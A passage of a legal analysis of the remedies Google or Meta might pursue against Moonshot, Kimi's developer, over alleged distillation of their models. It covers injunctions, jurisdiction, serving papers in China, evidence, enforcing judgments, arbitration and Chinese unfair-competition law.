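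Such an order would be most useful before K4's release, because an injunction normally binds only the defendant and those who knowingly act with it. It probably would not cover an American company that had independently downloaded Kimi. If a model was trained on Llama's outputs, Meta could ask for a much simpler order requiring the developer to rename it. This would give Meta the credit that the licence promises without requiring Meta to estimate its monetary value.

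### Suing a company in Beijing

Google's general terms and API terms require disputes to be heard in Santa Clara County, California, and the Llama licence gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction. Meta's API terms probably specify California too, as its commercial terms usually do. If Moonshot accepted any of these agreements, it agreed that it could be sued there. If a reseller held the account, Google or Meta would have to show that Moonshot had aimed its conduct at the United States, for example by having millions of requests sent to American servers.

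The plaintiff must then deliver the court papers. China belongs to an international convention on serving documents but doesn't allow foreign plaintiffs to serve them by post, so the papers have to go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. American judges disagree about whether a plaintiff may use email instead. In a 2020 case involving a Chinese company, California's supreme court held that the parties could agree on a simpler method in their contract. Google could also serve a Moonshot affiliate in another country if that affiliate had accepted the terms.

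Getting evidence would be another obstacle. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. A California judge could still order Moonshot to produce its training records and, if it refused, could tell a jury to assume the records were unfavorable to Moonshot. Those powers would help Google only if Moonshot defended the case. If Moonshot ignored the lawsuit, the court could enter a default judgment.

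China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments, but its courts can enforce American judgments on the basis of reciprocity, meaning that American courts would do the same for Chinese ones. A court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles judgment in 2017, and other Chinese courts have since enforced American ones. A modest award for breach of contract would therefore have some chance of being enforced if Google had served the papers properly. Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce damages that exceed the actual loss, or an order to withdraw Kimi. They can also refuse on public interest grounds, and that is a real risk here because China's government has publicly defended its companies.

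Arbitration could work better. China has joined the New York Convention, under which courts in most countries enforce private arbitrators' awards, and Google Cloud has used arbitration clauses for many of its Asian customers. If Moonshot used Gemini through such a contract, Google could collect damages more dependably than under the ordinary API terms.

Google or Meta could instead sue in China under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Since October 2025, this law has explicitly prohibited businesses from using fraud, or evading technical controls, to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds. The plaintiff must also show harm to its own interests and to fair competition. Google or Meta could cite a 2016 case in which a Beijing court ruled for the social network Weibo against Maimai, a networking app that had taken user data through Weibo's API beyond what their agreement allowed. The court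 awarded Weibo two million yuan, then about $300,000.

In a more recent case, Beijing's intellectual property court found in 2025 that a company had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of an AI model that Douyin, TikTok's sister app, used to make people look like cartoon characters. This ruling is harder to apply to distillation, which copies neither. Google would also have to explain how it "held" an answer that did not exist until Moonshot requested it. Moonshot could add that Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China and so had no customers there to lose. The claim is possible, but fake accounts would again support it much better than distillation alone.

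The remaining option is to collect money outside China. Moonshot sells Kimi to foreign developers, so an American court could order a customer or payment company that owes Moonshot money to pay Google instead. Singapore's courts can enforce foreign money judgments without a treaty, which would help if a Moonshot affiliate there had accepted the terms and collected the company's overseas revenue.

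Google could not collect a debt from Moonshot by seizing the computers it rents abroad, because the data centres own them. Google might be able to claim a deposit or an unused prepayment. It could not simply collect from Moonshot's investors Alibaba and Tencent, because investors are not normally responsible for a company's debts.
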